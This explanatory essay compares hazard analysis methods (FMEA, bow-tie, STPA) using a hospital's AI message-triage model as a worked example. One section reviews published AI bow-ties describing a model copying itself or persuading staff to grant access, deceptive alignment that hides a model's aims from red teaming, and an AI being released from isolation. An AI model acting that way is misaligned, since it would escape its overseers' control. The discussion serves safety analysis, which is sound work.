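Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. When 15 models judged whether statements were true, the correlation between their answers averaged about 0.25 on the false ones.

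Suppose the hospital replaces its keyword rule with a second language model that also misses 3% of urgent messages. If the two models' errors were independent, 0.18 urgent messages a week would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about 1.6 would. The second model would still be a better barrier than the keyword rule, but it would catch about 73% of the first model's misses rather than the 97% expected from its test score. The correlation comes from a different task, so the hospital would need to measure the correlation between its own models' errors.

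Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to judge the statements using the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

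Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

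A barrier that uses different information from the others is more promising. The car's neural network relied on cameras and its emergency brake on radar, so a blurred camera affected only the network. At the hospital, a patient who phones is responding to symptoms, not to the text of the message.

This difference matters when the translation program drops a negation. Suppose this error hides an urgent symptom about five times a year. The rule, the spot check and the late call-back all depend on the same false English text, so only the patient's phone call still works. It fails a quarter of the time, so the hospital should expect more than one harmed patient a year. Multiplying the failure chances of all four barriers, as if they failed independently, would give one every 13 years. Fault-tree analysts look for such weaknesses by listing minimal cut sets, which Touzet and colleagues describe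 as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. A vague message causes the top event only if the model, the rule and the spot check all fail, whereas one mistranslation can be enough.

*Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* points out that management and safety culture can also link barriers. At the hospital, one budget cut could end the spot check and slow the call-backs.

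### Bow-ties proposed for AI

Most bow-ties that researchers have proposed for advanced AI are sketches without frequencies, and several have weaknesses when checked against the rules for barriers.

In the first of Koessler and Schuett's two examples, the top event is an AI model copying itself during or just after training. The causes include the model having access to the training software and the model persuading someone to give it access. The preventive barriers include disconnecting the system from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. These are good barriers because each could stop the copying. However, access controls also appear on the right of the diagram as a way to limit the damage afterwards. If the model has already got past those controls, a team should not assume they will be as effective the second time.

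In Koessler and Schuett's second example, users get around a model's usage limits. They might open many accounts, steal other people's access keys or use one key on several devices. The resulting harm could be that they train a rival model on the outputs. On the right of the diagram, Koessler and Schuett list automated alerts, human review and account suspension. Under CCPS's test, these look like one barrier, since the alert detects, the reviewer decides and the suspension acts. Multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were three separate barriers would greatly understate the risk. Koessler and Schuett also recommend keeping some of these diagrams secret, because they could show a malicious user where the defences are.

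The bow-tie from Touzet and colleagues centres on people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. One cause is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. The preventive barriers are red teaming (testers trying to provoke bad behaviour), limits on computing power and tools for examining the model's internal workings. Red teaming can detect a problem, but it prevents nothing unless someone can block the release. It is also poorly suited to deceptive alignment, since a model that hides its aims may behave well during the test. The barriers on the right side of the diagram are an internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and a prepared response to incidents.

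*Embedding safety in ML development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats misalignment as the source of danger. Its two threats are optimisation, meaning how hard an AI pursues its goal, and influence over the world. Unusually, the post explains how nearly every barrier could fail. For example, developers could isolate an AI from the outside world, but someone might let it out. The post also lists identifying power-seeking behaviour as a preventive measure, but notes that this is not really a barrier because it does not stop the behaviour. Other analysts could usefully write down how each of their barriers could fail.

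Bow-ties are also useful in interviews. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used a simple version to ask developers of AI agents about their safeguards.

### Objections and linked diagrams

Koessler and Schuett's main objection is that a bow-tie oversimplifies by assuming a straight chain of causes and ignoring interactions, which makes it unsuitable for problems such as competition between AI companies. According to the LessWrong post, this is true, but a more accurate model can be so complex that it distracts people from what matters. That reply is fair for the hospital's missed messages, where the path from cause to harm is short, but much less convincing for a race between companies, where each company's response changes what the others do.

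Aviation specialists have been more critical of bow-tie analysis. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at the UK Civil Aviation Authority, where 21 participants tried the method on example scenarios. They found it useful for conventional hazards but concluded that it was not appropriate for higher levels of automation, because it could not adequately capture systems that learn or how people interact with them. Their conclusions are informed opinion, since the workshop did not test the alternatives. The consortium also considers its own AI tools too immature to determine which method would suit them best.

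Hartsell and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They accept that bow-ties describe linear paths, but their software recalculates the risk as the car drives, using current information about rain, blurred cameras and unfamiliar scenes. Across 600 simulated runs, its estimates correlated strongly with collisions. However, the causes and barriers stay as the analysts drew them, so the software cannot identify a cause that the analysts overlooked.

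Gradual harms are also difficult because they may have no clear moment to use as the top event. If the hospital's model slowly gets worse at handling translated messages, no single message marks when the service becomes unfair. One solution is to define the top event as crossing a limit. The food industry sets critical limits at key steps in production, and Merrett and colleagues describe the same approach in water treatment, where a breach can indicate at once that the water may be unsafe. The hospital's top event could be "the model misses more than 5% of translated urgent messages over four weeks". This gives staff a clear signal to act on, but the limit is partly arbitrary, and patients can be harmed before the service reaches it.

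The last objection is that each diagram covers only one event. Merrett and colleagues respond by linking diagrams. They drew five for an imaginary water supply, from source protection to the customer's tap. Unsafe water leaving one stage became a threat in the next stage's diagram. They argue that a single diagram can miss how poor performance at one stage affects the barriers at later stages.

The hospital could link its two queues this way. In the diagram for the flagged queue, the top event would be "nurses receive more flagged messages than they can read on time". One consequence is that urgent flagged messages wait too long. Another is that the manager moves the spot-check nurse to the flagged queue, which removes a barrier from the first diagram. If the model still misses six urgent messages a week and the rule catches half, the number left waiting in the routine queue rises from 1.8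 to 3.

Linked diagrams still run in one direction. Suppose the safety board responds to the overload by making the model flag fewer messages. The nurses catch up, but the model misses more urgent messages. After complaints, the board reverses the change and the overload returns. A chain of bow-ties can show each of these events, but not the board reacting to the results of its own decisions.

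## Carrying out an STPA on the people and software in control

An STPA covers the people who make decisions about a deployment as well as the software. At the hospital, that includes the safety board, which sets the threshold and may change it after seeing the results. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps. The team names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, and works out why a person or program might give them. The team can return to earlier steps, since later ones often reveal a hazard or controller it had missed.

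### Losses and hazards

To find the losses, the team lists the people with a stake in the system, asks what they value and writes down the loss of it. The hospital's patients value their health, their privacy and fair access to care, which gives three losses:

- L1: A patient comes to harm from delayed care.
- L2: Private medical information leaks.
- L3: Patients who need translation get worse access to care.

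The team then writes the hazards, each with the losses it could lead to:

- H1: An urgent message goes unread for more than an hour [L1].
- H2: Urgent messages that need translation wait longer than other urgent messages [L1, L3].
- H3: Someone outside the patient's care team can read a message [L2].

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The service handles messages unsafely" doesn't specify what to prevent. They also suggest combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

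The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the system. H1 becomes "a nurse must read every urgent message within an hour". A second constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway: "if an urgent message has gone unread for an hour, staff must find out and arrange care". Neither constraint specifies a solution. The keyword rule from the bow-tie might help to satisfy the first, but including it now would discourage the team from looking for something better.

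### Who controls what

In the control structure, controllers sit above the things they control. Arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. The hospital's diagram has six control actions:

| Control action | Controller | What the controller needs to know | What it learns now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set threshold | Safety board | Share of urgent messages flagged, and whether nurses can read all the flagged messages on time | Monthly report on the share flagged |
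| Approve update | Safety board | How the new version treats this hospital's messages | Vendor's own test results |
| Release update | Vendor | Whether the hospital is ready for it | Date of the board's approval |
| Route message | Language model | Whether the message is urgent | Text of the message, sometimes translated |
| Override label | Nurse | Whether the patient needs care soon | Text of the message and the patient's record |
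| Assign staff | Nurse manager | How many flagged messages are waiting | Queue display |

The third column describes each controller's process model, meaning the beliefs it acts on. Leveson and Thomas derive these from the controller's responsibilities. In their aircraft example, a brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and it needs the wheel speeds to determine that. The same reasoning shows that the hospital's board can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how much the nurses can read, but nobody gives it that information.

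Missing feedback can make a part seem faulty. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Adding the dip to the software would give pilots the cue they lacked, whereas stronger pedals would only withstand the extra force.

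A command arrow in the diagram shows only that a controller can send a command, not that anyone obeys it. The team doesn't need to spend long deciding whether an arrow is a command or feedback. If it mislabels a command as feedback, it will skip that arrow in the third step but should find the same problem in the fourth, which covers missing and delayed feedback.

### Finding the unsafe control actions

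A command can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. With six control actions, the hospital's team has 24 prompts to consider. Some of the results are:

| Control action | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Set threshold | Given | Board lowers the threshold when the model would then flag more messages than nurses can read within an hour [H1] |
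| Set threshold | Not given | Board leaves the threshold alone when a new illness produces urgent messages that the model scores low [H1] |
| Approve update | Given | Board approves an update that does worse on translated messages [H1, H2] |
| Release update | Wrong time | Vendor releases an update that raises the number of flags before the manager has arranged more staff [H1] |
| Route message | Given | Model sends an urgent message to the routine queue [H1] |
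| Override label | Not given | Nurse leaves the routine label on a message that describes chest pain [H1] |
| Assign staff | Stopped too soon | Manager moves nurses off the flagged queue while messages are still waiting [H1] |

The last type applies only to commands that continue over time. A manager assigns nurses for a whole shift, and a threshold stays in force until the board changes it. Routing a message, approving an update, releasing it and overriding a label are single acts, so four of the 24 prompts do not apply. Other prompts have several answers. For example, the board can set the threshold too low or too high.

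Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, meaning that there is no fifth type. A team can still miss a context in which a command is unsafe, such as patients starting to describe a new illness.

Each entry needs a controller, a type, a command, a context and a link to a hazard. The context should be the actual circumstances, as in "Board lowers the threshold when the nurses don't have time." Teams often get this wrong. They might give the outcome instead, as in "Board lowers the threshold, causing harm to patients", or a belief, as in "Board lowers the threshold when it wrongly believes the nurses have time", which belongs in the fourth step.

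The team lists an error even if an existing safeguard might catch it. For example, a nurse's spot check may catch an urgent message that the model has sent to the routine queue, but the team still lists the model's error because, in the worst case, the spot check misses the message.

The team then reverses each entry to get a constraint on the controller. The first row becomes "the board must not set a threshold at which the model flags more messages than nurses can read within an hour".

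### A loss scenario in which nothing fails

In the fourth step, the team explains how each unsafe control action could occur. The controller might break down, follow a poor decision rule, receive an unsafe command from another controller, or have a false belief about the system. In that last case, the team also has to explain why the feedback didn't correct the belief.

The board's decision to lower the threshold could leave the nurses with more flagged messages than they can read on time. In the FMEA example, a lower threshold caught 198 urgent messages a week by flagging 900 messages in all. If the model instead had to flag 1,500 to catch the same 198, a third of the flagged messages would be late, because the nurses can read only 1,000 on time.

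| Per week | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages flagged | 194 | 198 |
| Other messages flagged | 406 | 1,302 |
| All flagged messages | 600 | 1,500 |
| Flagged messages read on time | 600 | 1,000 |
| Urgent messages flagged but read late | 0 | 66 |
| Urgent messages not flagged | 6 | 2 |
| Urgent messages unread for more than an hour | 6 | 68 |

The model flags what it should at the new setting, the nurses work at their planned speed and the display works. The board also follows its own sensible rule of missing as few urgent messages as possible. Even so, about eleven times as many urgent messages wait too long.

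The figure of 66 assumes that lateness falls evenly on all flagged messages (198 × 500 ÷ 1,500). The order in which nurses read the messages could change it a lot. The 600 messages that passed the old threshold, including 194 urgent ones, still have the highest scores. If nurses read the highest-scoring messages first, they should reach nearly all of these in time, leaving only about four urgent messages at risk of being read late. Always reading the oldest message first could be worse than an even spread, because a backlog that never clears eventually delays every new message.

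Written out in full, the loss scenario reads:

*The board lowers the threshold when the model would then flag more messages than nurses can read within an hour. It does so because it believes that nurses read every flagged message on time. This was true at 600 messages a week. The board's monthly report covers the share of urgent messages flagged, and nobody reports reading times to the board. As a result, about 66 flagged urgent messages a week go unread for more than an hour [H1].*

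The feedback the board does receive makes things worse. Its next report shows that the share of urgent messages flagged has risen from 97% to 99%. The change therefore looks like a success, and the board might lower the threshold again. By the time a four-week report arrives, nurses will have read about 264 urgent messages late. The nurse manager can see the backlog on the queue display but has no authority over the threshold.

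The new threshold also leaves very little room for error. It keeps four more urgent messages a week out of the routine queue. If urgent messages are as likely to be read late as other flagged messages, that gain disappears once the model flags about 1,021 messages, which is 21 more than the nurses can read on time.

The team can now turn the constraint on the board into requirements that staff can carry out and check:

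| Type of result | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Requirement before a change | The clinical software lead runs the proposed threshold on last month's messages and gives the board the expected number of flags, alongside the nurse manager's figure for how many nurses can read |
| Requirement in operation | The queue software counts flagged messages that are unread after an hour and sends the figure every day to a named person who can restore the old threshold |
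| Design recommendation | The queue shows the highest-scoring messages first |
| Test case | Staff rehearse a day at the rate of 1,500 flags a week |
| Leading indicator | The number of flags reaches 90% of what the nurses can read |

The daily figure goes to a named person because a board that meets once a month couldn't act on it in time. Each result traces back through the scenario and the unsafe control action to H1 and L1. If the hospital later hires more nurses, staff can see which requirements depended on the old capacity.

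Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing a scenario to a single cause, such as "board lacks data". A list of single causes is much like an FMEA, and it hides how the causes combine. In this scenario, the missing report mattered only because the board also had a rule that rewarded more flags.

The team must also look for safe commands that don't take effect. For example, a nurse marks a message as urgent, but the display doesn't refresh, so nobody else sees the change. To cover security, the team asks whether someone could cause the same problem on purpose. A person who sent the hospital hundreds of fake urgent messages could overload the nurses without changing the threshold.

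### Leveson's argument and the Moerdijk explosion

Leveson argues that accidents in which the parts work as intended have become more common, and that methods based on failures are therefore incomplete. The main reason is software, which usually causes harm when it does what its developers intended but they misjudged what the wider system needed.

Leveson's example is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst, and were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The system did this to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster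 than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The blast hit two people working nearby. It threw sections of the reactor 250 metres, according to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from KIVI, the Dutch engineering society.

The protection system and relief devices worked as designed, but the operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* uses an accident-investigation method based on the same theory as STPA to look for reasons why such actions made sense at the time. The operators had no training in starting up the plant and expected alarms during a start-up. The control system didn't show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. There were also too few sensors to detect the hot spots.

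Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. KIVI traces this belief to a 1977 test at 130°C. Shell later changed the plant and adopted an improved catalyst, which did react. In KIVI's *Boom what happened*, a Shell safety engineer explains that the company had left this reaction out of its test programme because staff considered ethylbenzene inert. Similarly, the hospital board's belief about its nurses was true when the board formed it, and nobody checked it again after conditions changed. Leveson recommends writing down such assumptions and monitoring them, which at Moerdijk would have meant checking for changes in the catalyst.

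Some safety researchers think Leveson's criticism of older methods is unfair. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Leveson had compared to a row of falling dominoes. A falling domino knocks over the next, but when a barrier fails in Reason's model, the next one normally holds, so each failure is necessary for the accident but none is enough to cause it. Reason also traced the holes in barriers to decisions managers might have made years before. Hopkins sees nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach and calls it very similar to Reason's.

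Hopkins seems right about Reason. The untested catalyst fits the Swiss cheese model well because it was a weakness that lay hidden for years. The closed flare route fits less well because a safety device defeated another protection by working as intended. A bow-tie team could record this as a condition that weakens the venting of gas, but only if it noticed the connection. Bow-tie specialists have tried to account for such cases. Slater and Hill propose an extended bow-tie in which barriers can interact in non-linear ways. McLeod lists bow-tie analysis separately from methods that assume a linear chain of causes, arguing that a team can examine how controls fail whatever the path to the accident.

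In slides on the website of the research institute SINTEF, Leveson asks more modestly whether the chain-of-events model gives the most useful explanation, not whether it is right or wrong. The Moerdijk explosion supports Leveson's argument that accidents can happen without failures. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the explosion, because Leveson analysed it afterwards, using the official investigation. An STPA team that shared the plant's belief about ethylbenzene might have written it down as a fact. STPA would have given the team a useful reason to ask how they knew, but no guarantee that they would catch the mistake. Leveson acknowledges that there are few scientific comparisons, and the one that Leveson rates most highly, at a fertilizer plant, didn't include FMEA or bow-ties.

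### What PHASE changes for AI

Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook mainly with aircraft and other engineered systems in mind. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to three AI systems to see how much would carry over. They found that the steps needed only a few adaptations, and turned these into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety.

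PHASE adapts STPA by adding losses of performance, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and sociotechnical losses, such as reduced privacy or autonomy. Engineers are unlikely to think of all these unaided, so Rismani and colleagues recommend starting from published lists of AI harms, regulations and consultation with the communities affected. PHASE also suggests where to draw system boundaries, such as around data collection, model development or everyday use. It sorts unsafe control actions by whether they come from a malfunction, from a poor design decision or misuse, or from bad communication between teams.

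The first case was a Dutch system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, and doctors make the final decision. The analysis showed that the control structure depends on hospital policy. The alert is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls them. The analysis also found that, when preparing the training data, the team might mistakenly include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. This would undermine the system, which is meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything.

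The second case was a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses for individual patients. The software learns by trial and error and acts through an artificial pancreas, without a person approving each dose. The controllers included the learning program and the insulin pump. One unsafe control action was the pump failing to release enough insulin at a given time. Besides injury, the losses included the patient's comfort and autonomy.

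In the third case, artists used text-to-image models to plan videos, and the losses included creativity and diversity. The most useful finding was about the company, where an analyst responsible for AI ethics and safety gave training data requirements to a product manager, who passed them to the data scientists. The data scientists had no way to report back to the analyst, who therefore couldn't tell whether they had met the requirements. The analyst might also lack time to review the data before launch.

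These findings are plausible and specific, but they don't show how well PHASE works. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. Information about the sepsis system came mainly from one meeting and a published article, while information about the image models came from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. Nobody compared the results with those of another method or checked whether the hazards later occurred.

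However, *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to software that learns by trial and error, says that the original steps are clear for traditional engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. Rismani and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, noting that developers choose a model's structure and data but don't control what it learns. The hospital's team would meet the problem in the fourth step, where it can explain why the board lowered the threshold but may never find out why the model gave a particular message a low score. The requirement therefore has to specify the model's behaviour, for example by capping the share of translated urgent messages it may miss in testing.

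### Boundaries, long lists and social relations

The choice of boundary affects what the team can find and fix. If the hospital draws the boundary around the model and the nurses, the threshold is set outside it, and the team can only report that nurses receive too many messages. Including the board lets the team change how the board decides. The team could also include the finance committee that pays for nurses, or the regulator. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, but each new controller adds more commands, each with four more prompts to work through.

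Rismani and colleagues kept their diagrams manageable by drawing three boundaries for each case, or nine diagrams in all. Dividing a system this way can hide a problem that begins in one diagram and causes harm in another. A team that put the hospital board and the nurses in separate diagrams could easily miss the overload.

Even a small STPA produces a long list of scenarios. If the 20 remaining prompts at the hospital each lead to one unsafe control action, and each of those has five plausible causes, the team has 100 scenarios and little guidance from STPA on which to tackle first. Leveson and Thomas let the team rank results by the seriousness of the losses, but most of the hospital's scenarios lead to the same loss, harm from delayed care. An STPA would therefore rank the overload and the dropped negation in translation equally, although the overload would delay about 3,400 urgent messages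 a year and the dropped negation about five.

This omission is deliberate. Leveson and Thomas cite psychological research showing that people are very bad at estimating the chance of unusual events. They also report that teams on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards that could plausibly occur as marginal or extremely unlikely. That is a good reason to keep a scenario that sounds improbable, but a weaker reason to ignore frequency altogether, especially for a hospital that can count its late messages. A team can complete the STPA and then use counts to decide the order of work.

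Social relations can be hard to draw as commands and feedback. Rismani and colleagues mention shared decisions and social influence as examples. Suppose the hospital's nurses gradually stop overriding the model because colleagues treat each override as a waste of time. Nobody has ordered this, so the diagram has no arrow for it. The team could record the pressure as an influence on how nurses decide, since Leveson counts shared values as a form of control. But the handbook describes control as purposeful and closely related to authority, which doesn't fit a habit that a group has formed without intending to.

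Patients fit the diagram badly too. They would probably appear at the bottom, as part of the process that everyone else controls, although they have their own aims and may disagree with the hospital about what counts as urgent. The diagram can show their complaints as feedback, but only the people who draw it decide which losses it covers. Patients can influence that choice if the hospital includes them when it lists the losses, before it draws the diagram.

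## Comparisons on systems without AI

Most published comparisons of hazard analysis methods concern cars, aircraft and industrial plants. None of the studies described here applies FMEA, bow-tie and STPA to the same system. The researchers also tend to judge a method by how many entries it produces, but that count is weak evidence that the entries are correct or that nothing serious is missing.

### Students using fault trees, FMEA and STPA

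*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports the most carefully controlled of these studies. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. On each system, one group used fault trees, one used FMEA and one used STPA. The groups swapped methods between systems, so each group used every method once. An unusually able group or an easy system would therefore not favour one method overall.

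The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. Their task was to write software safety requirements. A typical requirement might be that the door must stay shut while the train is moving.

| Average per analysis | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
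| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |
| "Recall" per hour | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.229 |

Recall is normally the share of the real items that a method finds, so measuring it requires a complete list of those items. Nobody had such a list, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the number from all three. The three results add up to exactly 1, so the total appears to include every requirement the students wrote, with repeats counted each time another group reported the same one. If so, the STPA groups wrote about 44% of that total. This doesn't show what share of the important requirements they found, which could be nearly all or very few.

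The difference matters when one method produces longer lists. Suppose the hospital knew all 12 ways its service could delay an urgent message. An FMEA team writes 30 entries that include six of them, and an STPA team writes 90 that include nine. The true recall is 50% for FMEA and 75% for STPA, but the Stuttgart calculation would give 25% and 75%. It also would not show that the STPA team has to deal with ten entries for each real problem, compared with five for the FMEA team.

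Per minute, the STPA groups produced about 10% more than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault-tree groups (last row of the table). Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless describe fault trees and FMEA as more efficient than STPA because they took less time. The two-hour limit may have cut the STPA analyses short. The published mean, median and standard deviation fit times of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group probably worked up to the limit. More experienced analysts might be quicker. Leveson reports that cost comparisons outside the process industry have found STPA cheaper than other standard techniques, particularly after training and practice.

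The statistical tests rest on very little data. Because the students handed in joint reports, the experiment produced only nine results, three for each method. The published averages and spreads are enough to reconstruct the shares on each system, although not which system is which:

| Share of requirements | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Another system | 18% | 36% | 45% |
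| Remaining system | 21% | 32% | 47% |

STPA came first all three times. If the methods were equally productive, that would happen by luck about once in 27 experiments. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report a p-value of 0.021 for the difference between STPA and FMEA, but their test assumes that the results are independent. The results are shares of a total, so a larger share for STPA leaves less for the others. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA. It is weaker evidence about how many more, and it can't show whether the extra requirements would prevent accidents.

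Some choices in the design may also have helped STPA. An STPA produces constraints that are already close to safety requirements, whereas an FMEA team has to translate failures into requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and a list of control flaws from Leveson's own book on the theory behind STPA. Three members of their research group had tested the experiment beforehand, and one of them was developing software to support STPA. On the other hand, a few of the students already knew fault trees or FMEA, and the students did not know what the experiment was meant to show.

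### One collision-avoidance system and two analysts

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already published an STPA of the system. Another, with long industrial experience of FMEA, did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The STPA identified 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues call all these entries hazards, although many are component failures. They did not time the work precisely but estimated that the two analyses took about the same amount of time.

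They concluded that the methods gave similar results. However, their article contains two different counts of the overlap:

| | According to the text | According to the list of matches |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 13 | 11 |
| Found only by STPA | 9 | 11 |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The discrepancy arises because two of the STPA hazards are broad and each match two FMEA entries, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA entries. The text appears to subtract the 13 FMEA entries from the 22 STPA hazards, which leaves nine STPA-only hazards. Subtracting the 11 matched STPA hazards instead leaves 11. The article's percentages support the count of 11. For example, it classifies 18% of the STPA-only hazards as problems of interaction between components, which matches two out of 11 but no whole number out of nine.

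With the corrected count, the two lists share 11 of 30 hazards, or 37%. "Similar" fairly describes their length and broad types of hazard, but not the specific hazards they contain. A team using only FMEA would have missed 11 hazards, and one using only STPA would have missed eight.

In three of the hazards that the FMEA missed, the car brakes unnecessarily. STPA leads an analyst to these because one of its four prompts is to consider when giving a command would be harmful. The FMEA analyst mostly considered functions that stopped working or gave wrong values. An FMEA team could reduce this gap by asking what would happen if each function acted at the wrong moment. The FMEA also missed several cases in which a signal from one controller to another is missing or incorrect, such as a wrong assessment of collision risk.

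The STPA missed a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, slow performance by the operating system, and an attacker posing as a sensor. This is surprising, since a handover between driver and car is a control problem and STPA has a prompt for commands that come too late, but analysts can overlook hazards even with the right prompts. The STPA's age may also matter, since it dates from 2014, four years before Leveson and Thomas published their handbook. It treats sensor readings as commands and describes many hazards as the failure or malfunction of a part. This makes it resemble an FMEA, which could explain some of the similarity in the results.

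The size of the overlap also depends on who decides that two entries match. The STPA includes wrong input from the object-detection system, with faulty radar or cameras as a cause. The FMEA includes faulty output from the radar and camera. These look like the same problem, but the authors list them as separate findings. Yet they match a missing command to apply the brakes with frequent restarts of the whole system, which seem to have much less in common. The first author made the matches and the second reviewed them, so each was comparing their own work with the other's.

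Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has little human input, although a driver has to respond to its warnings and can override its brakes. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging deployments such as the hospital's, where most of the trouble comes from what the board, the manager and the nurses do. The STPA gave more causes for each hazard than the FMEA, including delayed and corrupted signals. The FMEA gave each failure a priority, although on a reversed detection scale.

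The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The 21 FMEA entries cover 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and the STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If the STPA's 22 hazards are also 58% of all the hazards in the system, the total is 22 ÷ 0.58, or about 38, which leaves eight on neither list. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It works only if the lists are independent. The estimate is too low when both methods easily find the same obvious hazards, and too high when they specialise in different ones. Because the matches here are so loose, the estimate of eight is only a reason not to assume that the combined list is complete.

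### Counting barriers and causes

*Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes in the Development and Testing* (Merrett et al., 2019) is the only one of these comparisons to include a bow-tie. It applies both methods to a small hydroponics installation in which software manages the water quality. The bow-tie contained 22 preventive barriers and seven recovery barriers. The STPA produced 204 causal factors, from which Merrett and colleagues developed 94 countermeasures.

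Barriers and countermeasures are both remedies, and STPA found about three times as many remedies as the other method (94 against 29). The larger ratio of seven to one (204 against 29) is not a valid measure of how much more STPA found, because it compares causes with remedies.

Even this comparison is uneven because a barrier is a larger unit than a countermeasure. The hospital's keyword rule, for example, is one barrier in a bow-tie, but an STPA team might write four requirements for the same protection: search every unflagged message within five minutes, move any match to the urgent queue, alert the software lead if the search stops, and review the keyword list each month.

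Some of the countermeasures would not count as barriers. Merrett and colleagues, for example, include information for users, which CCPS would treat as support for a barrier. A good bow-tie is also short by design, so comparing its number of entries with that of an STPA is not a fair comparison.

The counts matter to the people using the results. Merrett and colleagues found that the bow-tie gave designers broad requirements, while the STPA gave them specific ones for the software and hardware. To take an invented example, a programmer can build and test "stop dosing if the sensor has sent no reading for a minute" more easily than "prevent overdosing". The bow-tie showed more clearly than the STPA did which measures prevent the unwanted event and which limit the damage afterwards.

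Merrett and colleagues also report that the STPA identified several hazards with no visible connection to any barrier in the bow-tie. This finding is more informative than the totals because it can't result from splitting one measure into four. It doesn't show how serious those hazards were, or whether a bow-tie with a different top event would have included them.

### Using real incidents as the check

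A better test is whether an analysis anticipates something that later goes wrong. Leveson describes such a test, conducted at a fertilizer plant and published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022. It compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team reviews a design and asks how conditions such as flow or pressure could deviate from what the designers intended. The evidence about FMEA and bow-ties is therefore indirect. Leveson calls HAZOP a very powerful method that looks at deviations as well as failures, so it may be harder to outperform than FMEA.

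A qualified team carried out the HAZOP on the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the system went into operation, and recommended 436 actions. Independent reviewers looked for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP had missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when a unit called the methanator tripped. An STPA team that did not know about the fire then analysed the same system, using only information from before it started up. According to Leveson, the STPA team anticipated the causes and recommended changes that would have prevented the fire, with less than half as many people as the HAZOP and in less than half the time.

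This is stronger evidence than a count of entries because something outside both analyses shows which one was right. The STPA team also knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team did. Leveson's summary lists other problems that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, such as missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers and operators' wrong assumptions about the automation. These are very similar to the problems in the hospital example.

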